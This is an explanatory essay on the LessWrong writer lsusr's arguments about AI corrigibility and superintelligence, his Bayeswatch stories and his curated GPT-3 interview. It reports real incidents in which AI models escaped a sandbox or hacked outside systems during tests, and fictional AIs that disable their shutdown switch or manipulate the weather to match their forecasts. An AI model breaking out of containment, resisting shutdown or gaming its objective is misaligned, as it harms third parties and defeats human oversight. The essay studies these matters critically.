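# lsusr's fiction, dialogues and arguments about AI

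## Who is lsusr, and what does he think about AI risk?

lsusr is the pen name of a writer on LessWrong, a public forum, founded in 2009, for essays and debate on rationality and artificial intelligence. He works in software and machine learning. Much of his writing on AI dates from 2021, when he published a post on how brains learn, a story series called Bayeswatch and two sets of predictions about the road to superintelligence. He has also staged conversations with GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) which OpenAI released in 2020. In the summer of 2026 he looked back at Bayeswatch and wrote about what he had got right and wrong.

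Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that can do the whole range of that work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and many people on LessWrong expect an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. lsusr agreed with them about one kind of machine, but he doubted that a superintelligence has to be of that kind. He worried more about what people would do with a superintelligence.

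### The argument he called shaky

In *Book Review: The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian*, lsusr admitted that he had come to Christian's book on machine learning with an ax to grind. (He ended up praising it, through gritted teeth.) A reader asked why. lsusr answered that in off-the-record conversations about AI safety he kept hearing one chain of reasoning, which tended to shut the conversation down and was hard to check against any evidence. In paraphrase:

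1. Machine learning is growing more powerful fast, and if the trend continues it will soon overtake people.
2. Machine learning is the same thing as artificial intelligence, which is the same thing as a world optimizer.
3. A world optimizer can easily turn the universe into paperclips by accident.
4. So machine learning has to stop advancing until somebody solves the philosophical and mathematical puzzle of alignment.

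A world optimizer is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some preferred future state of the world. The standard example in AI risk is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which, with enough power, uses up everything else, including people, as raw material.

lsusr did not attribute this argument to AI researchers, and he did not even call it wrong. He had just heard it argued badly too many times. He mostly accepted the claim about growth, though he wanted to separate raw power from sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. He accepted the paperclips too, in theory. What he rejected was the equation of machine learning with a world optimizer, because it settles by definition something that people ought to find out. Perhaps a superintelligence is easy to build and a world optimizer is hard.

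He gave an example in *Re: Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion With Eliezer*, a point-by-point reply to a summary of the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has separate parts for judging positions, choosing moves and predicting reward. If someone kept only the part that judges positions and made it superhumanly good, the result would be a kind of superintelligence, but it would never make a move.

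lsusr is right, as a point of logic, that a machine learning system need not be a world optimizer. A program that sorts X-rays uses machine learning and doesn't steer the world. But the case for caution requires only one sufficiently strong world optimizer, built by anybody, and lsusr conceded nearly everything about such a system. He agreed that without alignment it would end the world, that it would manipulate people, and that it could take over with "computer hacking, social engineering and bribery", without exotic technology. He also agreed that its builders would get only one try. His solution was to build several harmless superintelligences first, so much depends on whether these are possible and useful enough to help.

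### Machines with no world to optimize

lsusr made his case for the harmless sort in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was writing about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. If a system cares only about how the world ends up, then a person reaching for the off switch is an obstacle, and the system has a reason to get around that person. Theorists call such a system consequentialist, which for lsusr's purposes is another word for a world optimizer.

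lsusr wrote that an intelligence can avoid being consequentialist in two obvious ways. It can be local, a term he borrowed from physics, which means the system is defined only by things within some small distance ε > 0 of it in space and time, so its definition doesn't include far-off states of the world. Or it can be stateless, like a program built from pure functions, which maps each input to an output and keeps nothing between calls.

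He then ranked the three by difficulty. Stateless systems are the easiest to build because they are just mathematics. Local systems come next, since engineers have only physical parts to work with and physics is local. A consequentialist system is the hardest because its builder has to get parts that respond only to their surroundings to act, in effect, on the whole world. In his reply to the summary of Yudkowsky, he added the commercial reason that AGI will need a lot of computing power and stateless programs are easier to spread across many machines.

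His example is a machine in the first Bayeswatch story that designs things for use in space. People give it the prices of components and it returns a design. It can model how the solar system works, but it has no concept of the solar system as a real place. lsusr argued that corrigibility is "almost the default" for such a machine because it has no outside world to optimize. He was firm that this follows from the kind of program it is, and does not depend on the machine being stupid or locked in a box.

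Byrnes replied that he felt stuck in the middle. He read Yudkowsky as expecting powerful AI to care only about future states, and lsusr as expecting it not to care about them at all. Byrnes wanted an AI that cares about future states and also about other things, such as people remaining in control throughout. (lsusr thought this still amounted to optimizing the future, and that any bug in the part about control would bring back the paperclip problem.) Byrnes's main objection was about how capable an AI could be without caring about future states. Sooner or later, he wrote, somebody will build a dangerous consequentialist AGI, and the world will need a safe AI that can deal with it, perhaps by doing original alignment research or inventing powerful technology. Such work requires reasoning from ends to means and setting new subgoals along the way. He explained in a comment on the reply to the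 Yudkowsky summary that this is because the space of possible ideas is far too big to search without a purpose, and a system that searches with a purpose is a world optimizer by default.

A chess program that takes a board position and returns a move can be stateless, with no memory of the move before. If you call it forty times in a row, it will still checkmate you. Its lack of memory doesn't limit what happens when somebody keeps acting on its answers.

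Today's AI agents work much like that chess program. A language model keeps nothing between calls, and in 2026 lsusr counted this among the things he had got very right. But an agent runs the model in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a task, carries out whatever action it proposes, and adds the result and the model's own notes to the next input, repeating this for hours. The text and files serve as memory, so the agent pursues a goal over time even though the model is stateless. Agents also aren't corrigible, or even cautious, by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted the evidence that they weren't and carried on with the task.

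A more modest version of lsusr's idea still holds. When an agent's memory is text stored outside the model, people can read it, edit it, or delete it and start again, which nobody can do with a brain. This makes the agent easier to supervise, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to the world.

lsusr had a second safety idea, which he called a simplicity dial. He predicted that a superintelligence would have to keep its models simple as well as accurate, so its builders could turn up the weight on simplicity until they understood what it was doing. Deception is more complicated than honesty, so a high setting would also discourage deceit. Byrnes asked whether the settings simple enough to be safe overlap with the settings powerful enough to count as AGI. His hunch was that they don't, in which case the dial is mostly a way of not building AGI.

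Given both ideas, lsusr was fairly relaxed about accidents. He expected AGI designs to be "quirky and diverse", each with its own method of control, much as aiming a laser differs from aiming a rocket. He thought some designs would do nothing interesting until their builders had aligned them. He feared instead that an AI would take over the world because someone had told it to. He still opposed the secrecy that Yudkowsky's side recommended, because he thought closed projects hide who is making progress, so money and authority go to skilled politicians instead of the best scientists.

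lsusr returned to the worry about whose orders a machine follows, at much lower stakes, in *LLMs will soon disrupt algorithmic media feeds*, posted in the first half of 2026. He argued that YouTube's recommendation system is well aligned with its owner's targets of clicks and watch time but badly misaligned with its users. He predicted that a start-up would soon offer a feed of blogs in which a language model follows the reader's stated wishes, and that the big platforms would have to copy it. One reader objected that people often don't know what they want until they see it.

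### The algorithmic overhang

How did lsusr expect superintelligence to arrive? In 2021 his answer was that the computers were ready and the idea was missing. He called this an algorithmic overhang in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a short post whose main purpose was to put a forecast on the public record, with some of the technical reasoning deliberately left out. Readers pointed out that the usual name for the situation was a hardware overhang, and he conceded that the hardware was what had run ahead. He made five predictions:

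1. Today's neural networks, GPT included, learn so little from each piece of data that no amount of data or scale will let them beat the human brain in every domain. (He left out robotics, where he thought hardware was the limit.)
2. The brain uses a radically different core learning algorithm, which gains much more from additional data.
3. A handful of scientific papers, about as long and as hard as the ones Einstein published in 1905, could set out that algorithm.
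4. Once the mathematics is public, it will be running at scale on silicon in less than ten years.
5. Within ten years after that, it will be cheap enough for a venture-backed start-up to outdo the smartest person alive, unless something like a world war destroys the chip factories first.

When a reader asked how sure he was, lsusr replied, "I think it's at least 10%," adding that he thinks in bets and was confident enough to stake some reputation on this one. He was just as noncommittal about dates, saying he would buy AGI within 50 years at 2% and sell at 90%, which rules out very little. Such numbers make the forecast hard to grade, because someone who gives a claim a 10% chance has hardly been refuted when it fails. The predictions about the brain's algorithm are also conditional on a discovery that nobody has made yet, so only the one about existing networks has really been tested.

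The reader who answered in most detail gave the prediction about existing networks a 95% chance and the one about the start-up far less than 1%. This reader doubted the start-up prediction because of hardware. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and a computer has roughly as many transistors, but each neuron has between 1,000 and 100,000 connections, while a transistor has perhaps ten. The reader later found a study in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron well.

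lsusr (2021), in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, explained his reasoning by going through four things that might be holding superintelligence back. He dismissed data, because the internet holds more of it than a person's genes and life experience put together. He dismissed hardware too, while admitting that this was controversial: he believed that more hardware for existing algorithms would not bring them to human level. Software was no obstacle if the brain's algorithm really is short, which he called "just gut instinct". If the instinct was wrong, he wrote, nobody would build a superintelligence by 2121. That left theory. Nobody knows how mammalian brains work, and in his view the whole delay came down to that. A working artificial mouse brain would be most of the way there, and he expected language to be easy to add.

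Publishing the algorithm would start a race. lsusr thought it more than 50% likely that a venture-backed start-up could use it to build a superintelligence on off-the-shelf hardware. If the algorithm needed far more hardware than that, governments might be able to restrict it the way they restrict nuclear weapons, but he thought this unlikely.

Readers challenged the assumption that advanced AI must be based on the brain. Donald Hobson argued that evolution may have stumbled on something horribly complicated, while deep learning is simple, so engineers could succeed with a method of their own. He also thought that there was probably more than one route, and that bigger computers running existing algorithms might be enough. When lsusr asked which algorithms, Hobson answered "Possibly GPT3 x 100" or reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a similar scale. Quintin Pope estimated that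 better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given result about every 16 months, and saw a reasonable case for progress continuing at its old pace, with no single breakthrough. Pope also suggested wiring human brains together. lsusr liked that idea but expected the technology to come too late to matter.

He had been interested in the brain's algorithm since at least April 2021, when he wrote about Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*. Backpropagation, or backprop, is the standard way to train an artificial neural network. The network makes a prediction, the program compares it with the right answer, and the error flows backward through the network to adjust every connection. Real neurons send signals in one direction only, so the brain can't do this directly. Predictive coding is the theory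 that the brain instead keeps a model of its surroundings and passes along only what the model failed to predict, while each connection adjusts using only information from its neighbors. Millidge and colleagues showed that these local adjustments converge on the ones backprop would have made, whatever the shape of the network.

lsusr concluded that the two methods are one algorithm on different hardware, and that the paper had permanently fused AI and neuroscience into a single mathematical field. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, linked to the post that month in *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation* and was less excited. The two fields remain very different in practice, he wrote, though he took the work as some evidence that natural and artificial intelligence are more alike than people had thought. The match also has a price, since the predictive coding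 network needed about 100 times as much computation. It has conditions as well: in later work, Millidge, Song and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, describe the approximation as one that holds "in various limits".

This is hard to reconcile with the overhang posts. If the brain runs on predictive coding, and predictive coding is essentially backprop, then the brain's core algorithm is not radically different from GPT's. One reader drew roughly that conclusion in April, in a comment on lsusr's own post. Others replied that nobody knows whether the brain uses predictive coding, or what else it does besides. lsusr may have had some additional mechanism in mind, perhaps among the insights he held back.

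His optimism has a worse problem. In his reply to the Yudkowsky summary, he said his favorite example of an AGI design nobody could align was one based on the human brain. So the discovery he expected to set off the race would steer competitors toward the kind of machine his safety ideas don't cover.

### From 2021 to 2026

In 2026, lsusr wrote that the most important thing he got wrong in Bayeswatch was that he "didn't know whether LLMs [large language models] would plateau below human-level intelligence". He sounded more certain in 2021, when he wrote that systems like GPT would stop improving because the planet doesn't have enough data and computing power, and predicted that scaling them up would not lead to AGI. His "at least 10%" does leave room for the uncertainty he now describes, but anyone who read those posts at the time would have expected a plateau.

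Events have largely proved him wrong on the practical question. The strongest AI systems of 2026 descend from the networks he was writing off, and he himself notes that AI is now solving long-open mathematical problems. He was right that these systems learn inefficiently, since they still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but he overestimated how much that would hold them back. He also expected language to follow once somebody built an artificial mouse brain, but language came first.

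But later models don't cleanly test his claim, which was about existing algorithms with more hardware. Besides adding hardware, developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, taught models to reason at length before answering, and gave them tools. Nobody can say how far GPT-3's methods would have gone with scale alone. The belief that what was missing had to come from neuroscience looks mistaken. Hobson's offhand guess, a much bigger GPT-3 or reinforcement learning at that scale, was closer.

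lsusr's sense of the pace has changed more than anything else. In 2021 he wrote code by hand. By the summer of 2026 he was managing several AI agents that wrote all of it, in a programming language he can't read, and he had stopped reviewing the results. His firm tried to estimate how much faster this was than working by hand before Claude, and the consensus came out somewhere between 10 and 1,000 times. He takes that as a sign that the world is "solidly past" the point at which better AI helps to make better AI.

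The estimate of 10 to 1,000 times is so wide that it amounts to a group of colleagues guessing. It also covers only how fast one company writes software, and building better AI involves other work, such as waiting for experiments to finish. METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic gave internal data, assessed the pace of AI progress itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the assessment still supports lsusr's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's figure is a better measure of that speed-up than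 the colleagues' estimate, and it is far below even the low end of their range.

In 2021 lsusr thought AI was still too far from the singularity, the point at which it starts to improve itself, for regulation to do more good than harm. He wanted people to notice what they would lose if AI development slowed down. By his own account, AI has now passed that point. In 2026 he wrote that people in AI alignment had come around to supporting a global cap on AI development, but he didn't quite say that he supported it himself.

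## What happens in Bayeswatch, and how have its predictions held up?

Bayeswatch is a series of thirteen numbered short stories that lsusr posted on LessWrong in 2021. The title combines Baywatch, the television show about lifeguards, with the name of Thomas Bayes, whose rule describes how to update beliefs on new evidence. In the stories, Bayeswatch is an international agency that registers and inspects AI systems and destroys the ones that misbehave. Governments back it, and a Chinese colonel waits for its agents' assessment before storming a factory in his own country.

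Most of the stories follow two Bayeswatch agents, Vi and her mentor, Molly Miriam. Vi joined for what was supposed to be an internship before college. Miriam is a veteran who smokes, lies easily on the phone and refuses to confirm or deny most things. lsusr told a reader that he got his plots by moving real machine learning failures into futuristic settings. He took the structure from *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov's 1950 collection about robots whose rules have unintended results, and added a pair of buddy-cop detectives.

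### Four machines that go wrong

In the first story, "Jewish Space Laser", the agents inspect an Israeli company whose AI designs spaceships. The company's chief engineer, Eitan, is sure the AI is safe. It is a stateless program with no concept of an outside world, and it runs inside a cage that blocks radio signals. To stop it from polluting the Earth, the engineers score its designs with a standard measure of environmental damage. They turn the measure off once a ship reaches escape velocity, because pollution doesn't matter in deep space.

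Vi watches a launch and realizes that the ship will propel itself with nuclear bombs, close enough to Earth to wreck electronics across the Middle East. The engineers try to shut it down, but the shutdown switch doesn't work. Miriam explains that the AI took a switch that stops the spaceship from working to be a bug, and fixed it. The company has to burn up its own rocket with a giant laser.

lsusr later used this machine as his example of an AI that is corrigible almost by default, but the story fits that argument poorly. Although the design program never resists anybody, the ship it designed can't be switched off, so the program's harmlessness didn't carry over to its product. The schematic showed the bombs, but nobody had looked at it because the engineers sent the AI's designs straight to the factory. lsusr has since adopted the same practice with his own code.

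In "Puppy Muffins", an AI learns the wrong concept. A Chinese factory uses the AI to design weightlifting equipment, and the engineers train it on pictures of people lifting weights, with the barbells marked. The AI locks the fire doors and suffocates the workers with argon from the fire suppression system. When soldiers bring out the bodies, the hands are missing. Nearly all the training pictures showed a hand on the barbell, so the AI had learned that hands are part of a barbell.

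The murders are invented, but a real image-recognition network has made the same mistake. *Inceptionism* (2015), by the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, describes how the network generated pictures of dumbbells with muscular arms attached. lsusr wrote in 2026 that it was harder to tell the machines in his stories what people value than it is in the real world, because most of his machines weren't language models. That's a fair correction, since a current model has learned that hands aren't part of a barbell, though it may not act on everything it has learned.

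In "A Study in Scarlet", someone paints the roof of the Glasgow Weather Prediction Center red. The center's AI is an oracle, meaning it is only supposed to answer questions. While at brunch, Miriam phones the secretary, pretends to be building management and confirms that the paint is wet. Then she texts the building's coordinates to an unnamed contact. A little over an hour later, a missile from orbit drops a bomb on the roof, destroying every computer in the building.

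She asks Vi only afterward what she would have done, hypothetically. Vi works out that the roof is visible only from the air and that the AI must have had it painted. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts can improve its score by forecasting better or by changing the weather to fit the forecast. This one had started trying to change the weather, and Vi adds that it couldn't yet tell reality from its simulations. One reader was unconvinced, suggesting that perhaps red was the cheapest rust-resistant paint, or the owners wanted aircraft to see the building in fog. The story never settles the question, and nobody can examine the AI by the time Vi is asked.

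"Mousetrap" is the best of the four. Miriam and Vi are burning paintings made by AI when Miriam remembers an early mission to a compound in California. An engineer there had built a powerful AI, which finished its task, rearranged the courtyard into a crystal garden, erased its own code and turned itself off. A photograph of the garden is the most beautiful thing Vi has ever seen. But the AI never removed a mine it had laid to protect the garden during construction, and the mine killed Miriam's mentor on the way out.

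The AI was indifferent to the agents rather than hostile. Many people in AI safety fear that indifference most from a superintelligence. Yet Miriam regrets the loss of the machines. She tells Vi that if somebody built that AI today, the agency would shut it down before it made anything, and she calls novel machines the greatest casualty of regulation.

### From inspections to war

The early stories are mostly separate cases. The fifth, "Hivemind", is about minds that merge, and lsusr now thinks it almost belongs in a different series. In "Mechwarrior", Vi leads a squad of battle droids against a cloning facility.

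The larger plot takes over in "Wildfire". A message appears on 99% of the world's Internet-connected devices, announcing that Bayeswatch is disbanded and that American, Chinese and Russian automated weapons will destroy its bases in an hour. The world's leaders are to report to the United Nations for instructions. Vi and Miriam escape with a briefcase taken from a freezer that opens only for people with antibodies to Z-Day, an artificial zombie plague. Z-Day was the first time a strong AI went rogue, and the cities it struck all had major stock exchanges.

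The agents' next plan is not easy to follow. By one reader's account, they release the old Z-Day AI, which they know how to beat, to draw out the new one and locate it. In "Zombies", this leads them to an underground complex at Natanz, in Iran, but their opponent, Sherine Fakhrizadeh, has already left. The Israelis killed her grandfather for his work in physics, and Bayeswatch killed her father for his work in computer science. The voice on the intercom belongs to an em, a computer imitation of Sherine that has been running the complex. Vi argues with it and then blows up its servers.

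Bayeswatch recovers briefly. "Spyware" is a comedy about the theory that bots produce most of what is on the Internet, and "Parabellum" returns to the merging of people and machines. In "The Singularity War", a six-hour missile exchange destroys every important chip factory, after which no ordinary human ever again leads an organization of more than a million people. Soldiers have to rely on cheap analog radios. One soldier reports that the Baltic AI and the Transsiberian AI have accused each other of going rogue. The people on the ground can't tell which machine to trust, so by this point it hardly matters whether somebody has solved alignment.

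The last story, "Spaceship", takes place at a headquarters about to fall. Its commander, Trinity, is a hivemind with Vi's access codes. She admits to her colonel that the ship he has been defending will carry no people, and that its life support system was propaganda. The ship is a von Neumann probe, a machine that can travel to other stars and build copies of itself. "Space is for our children," Trinity says. Eitan's laser clears a path for the probe through the debris in orbit.

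### Are the heroes the villains?

The series' political argument is plainest in Vi's shouting match with the em. Vi calls AI a threat to all life, while the em calls Bayeswatch a threat to all freedom and "a textbook case of regulatory capture", meaning a regulator that has come to serve private interests instead of the public.

lsusr gives the em plenty to work with. Vi gets into Natanz by surrendering at the gate, and she counts the seconds until the guards around her collapse from the Z-Day virus. Then she shoots them. Miriam, meanwhile, tells air traffic control that a rogue AI has released the virus and that she has the cure. Several details suggest that Vi brought the virus in herself, and at least one reader concluded that Miriam was blaming the AI for the agents' own crime.

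In the longest comment on "Zombies", a reader asks who the real baddies are and wonders whether Sherine might be the hero. The reader points out that Vi has killed children as well as soldiers who were close to bystanders, and suspects that both sides are villains in a turf war, since neither defers to courts, voters or treaties. The same reader questions the charge of regulatory capture, because that would require some private interest to have a way to take over the agency, such as through its funding or backroom deals, and the stories hadn't shown one. They do show in detail an agency that answers to nobody, which is bad but is a different problem from regulatory capture.

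Miriam's objection is better than Sherine's. In "Wildfire" she compares the world to a forest where putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up until any spark sets off a disaster. Similarly, an agency that immediately destroys every faulty AI loses the chance to learn from small accidents. Another reader saw the same problem in "Mousetrap". After what was apparently a very long time, the people in these stories still couldn't get AI to do anything really desirable, and the reader expected them to lose in the end.

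All this fits lsusr's aim of showing the downsides of a slowdown. But in 2026 he wrote that "Antimatter", the eighth story, exists mostly to emphasize that capping AI development would require a global regime. The two aims are compatible, because a policy can be both necessary and terrible. A story can make the downsides vivid, but it can't establish how large they are compared with the danger, and in this one the author decides how often the machines go wrong and how brutally the agents respond.

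### Has everyone come around to a global cap?

lsusr's remark that the alignment community has arrived at a global cap is too strong, although opinion has certainly moved his way. Krueger (2026), in a commentary for Fortune, urged people to demand that governments prevent the development of superintelligent rogue AI, and argued that nobody can rely on the AI companies for protection. Anthropic has taken a weaker position. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the company wants the world to be able to slow down work on the strongest AI systems, or to stop it for a while. Having the option to pause is a long way from a cap. The same newsletter reported that President Trump had signed an order for evaluating the most advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part.

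Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November 2026, after lsusr's retrospective. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The phrase fits better here than in "Zombies", because Amodei runs one of the companies the rules would cover.

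Many people who worry about AI now want some power to slow it down, but they disagree about a permanent limit, who would set it, and whether to use that power yet.

### lsusr marks his own predictions

Besides writing about language models and stateless programs, lsusr scored four predictions. He gave himself credit for three and admitted to missing one.

He wrote that he had correctly foreseen that AI would go through human-written computer systems "like a knife through butter". He also wrote that an AI breaking out of containment was science fiction in 2021 but no longer is, because of recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the OpenAI incident, a model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that was not supposed to have direct Internet access, and reached internal data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the model's usual refusals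 to hack for the test, so the incident is better evidence of how well the sandbox held than of how the model would behave in normal use.

The four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models were less of an escape, because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the Internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to hide it. CNN also reported a case involving Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

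The break-ins support lsusr's claim that AI can get through human defenses, but the comparison of those defenses to butter is more doubtful. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents in the fall of 2026. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in method, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Much of the software that AI breaks into easily has flaws that someone should already have fixed.

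lsusr overlooked a better match. The Claude models treated real systems as part of a simulation, and the oracle in "A Study in Scarlet" made much the same mistake when it took action in the real world without grasping how that differed from its simulations. The causes were different, since people had misinformed Claude while the oracle got confused by itself. Still, it's an impressively specific thing for a story about a painted roof to get right.

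His claim about biology is much weaker. lsusr wrote that "Wildfire" correctly predicted that biological threats would be among the early threats from powerful AI. (He didn't mean the zombies literally.) He also described the agency as founded after the plague, but in the story Bayeswatch already exists when Miriam joins on Z-Day and is sent into New York. More importantly, no AI has caused a mass-casualty outbreak. The prediction came true only in that serious people are afraid of one. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone trying to make biological or similar weapons.

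Not everyone finds the fear well founded. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, complained that a former Anthropic employee had warned of "extinction-level bioweapons" without elaborating. Cantrill objected that such answers always depend on vague extrapolation, and that the person giving this one was no expert on bioweapons. His objection is a reason to ask for details, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. The danger in the story is also somewhat different, since Anthropic worries about a person using AI to make a weapon, while on Z-Day the AI acts for itself.

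lsusr's third success is that people would make the high-level decisions for AI agents, as Vi does for her droids in "Mechwarrior". This has plainly happened, and his own job is an example. The stories give a less flattering reason for keeping people around, though. Under the agency's rules at least a tenth of any assault force has to be human, because an AI might hack the robots. In "Puppy Muffins" the Chinese army sends in only humans and leaves its droids outside. Vi assumes that the hacking threat must be severe, but Miriam corrects her: the droids are expensive.

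The miss lsusr admits to is failing to foresee drones at all. This is a little too harsh, because drones do come up in "Mousetrap", where Vi asks why the agency didn't send them into the compound and Miriam answers that an AI would have hacked them. But his great powers fight with aircraft carriers and F-15s, and nothing in the stories resembles the cheap drones that came to dominate the war in Ukraine.

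### Was it the first story of its kind?

lsusr presented Bayeswatch as the first of a type that *AI 2027* later made popular. He described that work as science fiction about a future under an international treaty limiting powerful AI, written to influence policy. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario about a fictional American company whose AI takes over more and more of its own research. It has two endings. In one, the company races on and a misaligned AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a while, switches to models that people can understand better, and survives.

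Both endings include agreements between the United States and China, but these come late, and neither ending is premised on a treaty that limits AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues also presented the work as a forecast and said they were not recommending the slowdown ending. They clearly hoped that people in government would read it, so lsusr is partly right about the purpose. He is also right that the slowdown is temporary and that the story ends with expansion into space. Trinity's probe, which carries no people, is closer to the ending in which humanity loses.

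The bigger problem with his claim is that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had most of the premise of Bayeswatch in 1984, 37 years earlier. In the novel, an international force called the Turing police keeps AI systems from growing too powerful. One character explains that every AI has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead. Turing agents, who operate under treaties, arrest the hero for helping an AI free itself, and the AI then kills the agents.

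The aim of changing AI policy distinguishes Bayeswatch from Gibson's work, but not from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about tiny killer drones by the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The film ends with Russell's appeal to ban such weapons, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Bayeswatch may be the first series to combine a global AI police force with an argument about AI policy, but that would be a narrow form of originality.

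### What readers made of it

Commenters on LessWrong mostly liked the stories, and several asked for more. One admired how lsusr had turned a crazy conspiracy theory into part of a hopeful future, while another called the same world a dystopia. The sharpest criticism came from a reader who compared lsusr's clipped sentences and sudden cuts to Gibson's and Peter Watts's. This reader wrote that Gibson and Watts build up a setting before they start leaving things out, while lsusr's setting was starting to feel "underpainted". For example, the chapter set in Iran showed very little of the country.

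There is little evidence that Bayeswatch influenced anyone outside the forum. By contrast, US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. lsusr says his stories showed foresight but doesn't claim that they changed any policy.

In 2021, a reader of "Puppy Muffins" suggested that the stories might end up in the training data of later GPT models, and thought it might even help if language models learned from short, memorable tales about obvious ways for AI to fail. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the web, so Bayeswatch may well have been included, but nobody has tested whether it helped.

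## What did his GPT-3 conversations and written dialogues show?

In 2021 lsusr published an interview with a GPT-3 simulation of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He explained in his opening line that he had used GPT-3 because the real Yudkowsky was busy. lsusr wrote a line under his own name, put Yudkowsky's name and a colon below it, and let the model predict the answer. He used OpenAI's ordinary web page for trying out the model, so GPT-3's information about Yudkowsky came from its general training data.

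The conversation is mostly about writing and rationality. The simulated Yudkowsky recalls being in a terrible mood in late 2001, when he decided to write a Harry Potter story with a rational hero, unlike the other characters, who were all really stupid. This memory looks invented, since the real Yudkowsky started publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in 2010. A few answers later, the simulated Yudkowsky advises writers not to make the main character the smartest person in the story. lsusr agrees and doesn't mention that Harry would break this rule.

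lsusr says that the study of rationality has moved from listing cognitive biases to building tools for finding the truth. The simulated Yudkowsky replies, in the best line of the conversation, that the biases are "temporary scaffolding" for the tools. GPT-3 added this metaphor to an idea that lsusr had already supplied. The simulation agrees with nearly everything lsusr suggests, while the real Yudkowsky agrees much less readily.

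At the end of the interview, lsusr turns to a thought experiment that the real Yudkowsky made famous, in which an AI locked in a box tries to get out. Escaping seemed an unfairly difficult task, so lsusr asks the simulated Yudkowsky to break the simulation instead. It answers that the only way out is for lsusr to kill it. He concedes that ending the interview would technically kill it. The model writes "You are killing me" three times, and writes it again after lsusr says goodbye.

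One reader found this terribly vivid. But near the start, before anything upsetting had happened, the simulation also repeated three times that it wasn't the real Yudkowsky. GPT-3 often got stuck in loops like that. The last loop reads as pleading partly because of the words it repeats and partly because lsusr stopped there.

### How much did lsusr choose?

lsusr didn't explain at first how he had produced the answers. One commenter suspected him of writing both sides and called LessWrong an "AGI death cult", which made it easy to ignore the complaint, but calmer readers agreed that he should have disclosed his method. He then added a note. He had written all of his own lines and GPT-3 had written all of Yudkowsky's, but he had run several attempts, sometimes with a different prompt, until he got good responses.

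In the comments, lsusr said he hadn't counted, but he rarely generated more than ten answers for a turn and never came close to a hundred. Sometimes the first one worked. He said changing the prompt mattered more than discarding answers. He sometimes kept half an answer and let GPT-3 continue from there, and he cut off answers that went on too long. In one attempt, GPT-3 had the economist Robin Hanson interrupt the conversation, and lsusr edited him out.

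He also posted five uncurated answers to each of two of his lines. All five replies to his greeting are usable, and "Let's get this over with, then" is funnier than the one he published. The replies to his remark about biases and tools are much worse, and none is as good as the scaffolding answer. One is just "Yes." Another changes the subject to what readers might be interested in. The most long-winded one claims that the grand theory of rationality is both correct and useless, plugs a book without naming it, and concludes that reason persuades nobody. An answer about some notecards eventually makes a sensible point, that the trick is to notice your biases rather than get rid of them.

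lsusr hadn't kept the answers he rejected, and he made these ten specially for the comment. So they don't reveal how many bad answers he went through for each good one. They do suggest where GPT-3 needed him. It could manage a line of banter by itself, but over a paragraph it tended to lose the thread.

One reader felt misled by this, writing that failure to stay coherent over a long text was one of GPT-3's crippling defects and that a person had hidden it. Another commenter replied that many such posts are mainly meant to be fun, in which case the number of attempts doesn't matter, but allowed that the question was reasonable here because this post was also about simulation. Others said that anybody who had used GPT-3 would assume the author had picked the best answers. That is a poor defense, because the people who got the wrong impression were those who hadn't used it. Disclosure takes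 one sentence. A similar piece, *AI Tim Ferriss Interviews AI Marcus Aurelius (GPT-3)*, opens with a note that the author picked the best responses.

### Counting the choices in bits

Another reader proposed measuring this kind of help with the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. It would compare the text GPT-3 would produce by itself with the text that ends up in blog posts. The proposed rule splits the model's possible continuations into two equally likely halves. Choosing a half counts as one bit, or zero if the author flips a coin for it. Choosing among four options, such as three new paragraphs and going back a step, therefore counts as two bits.

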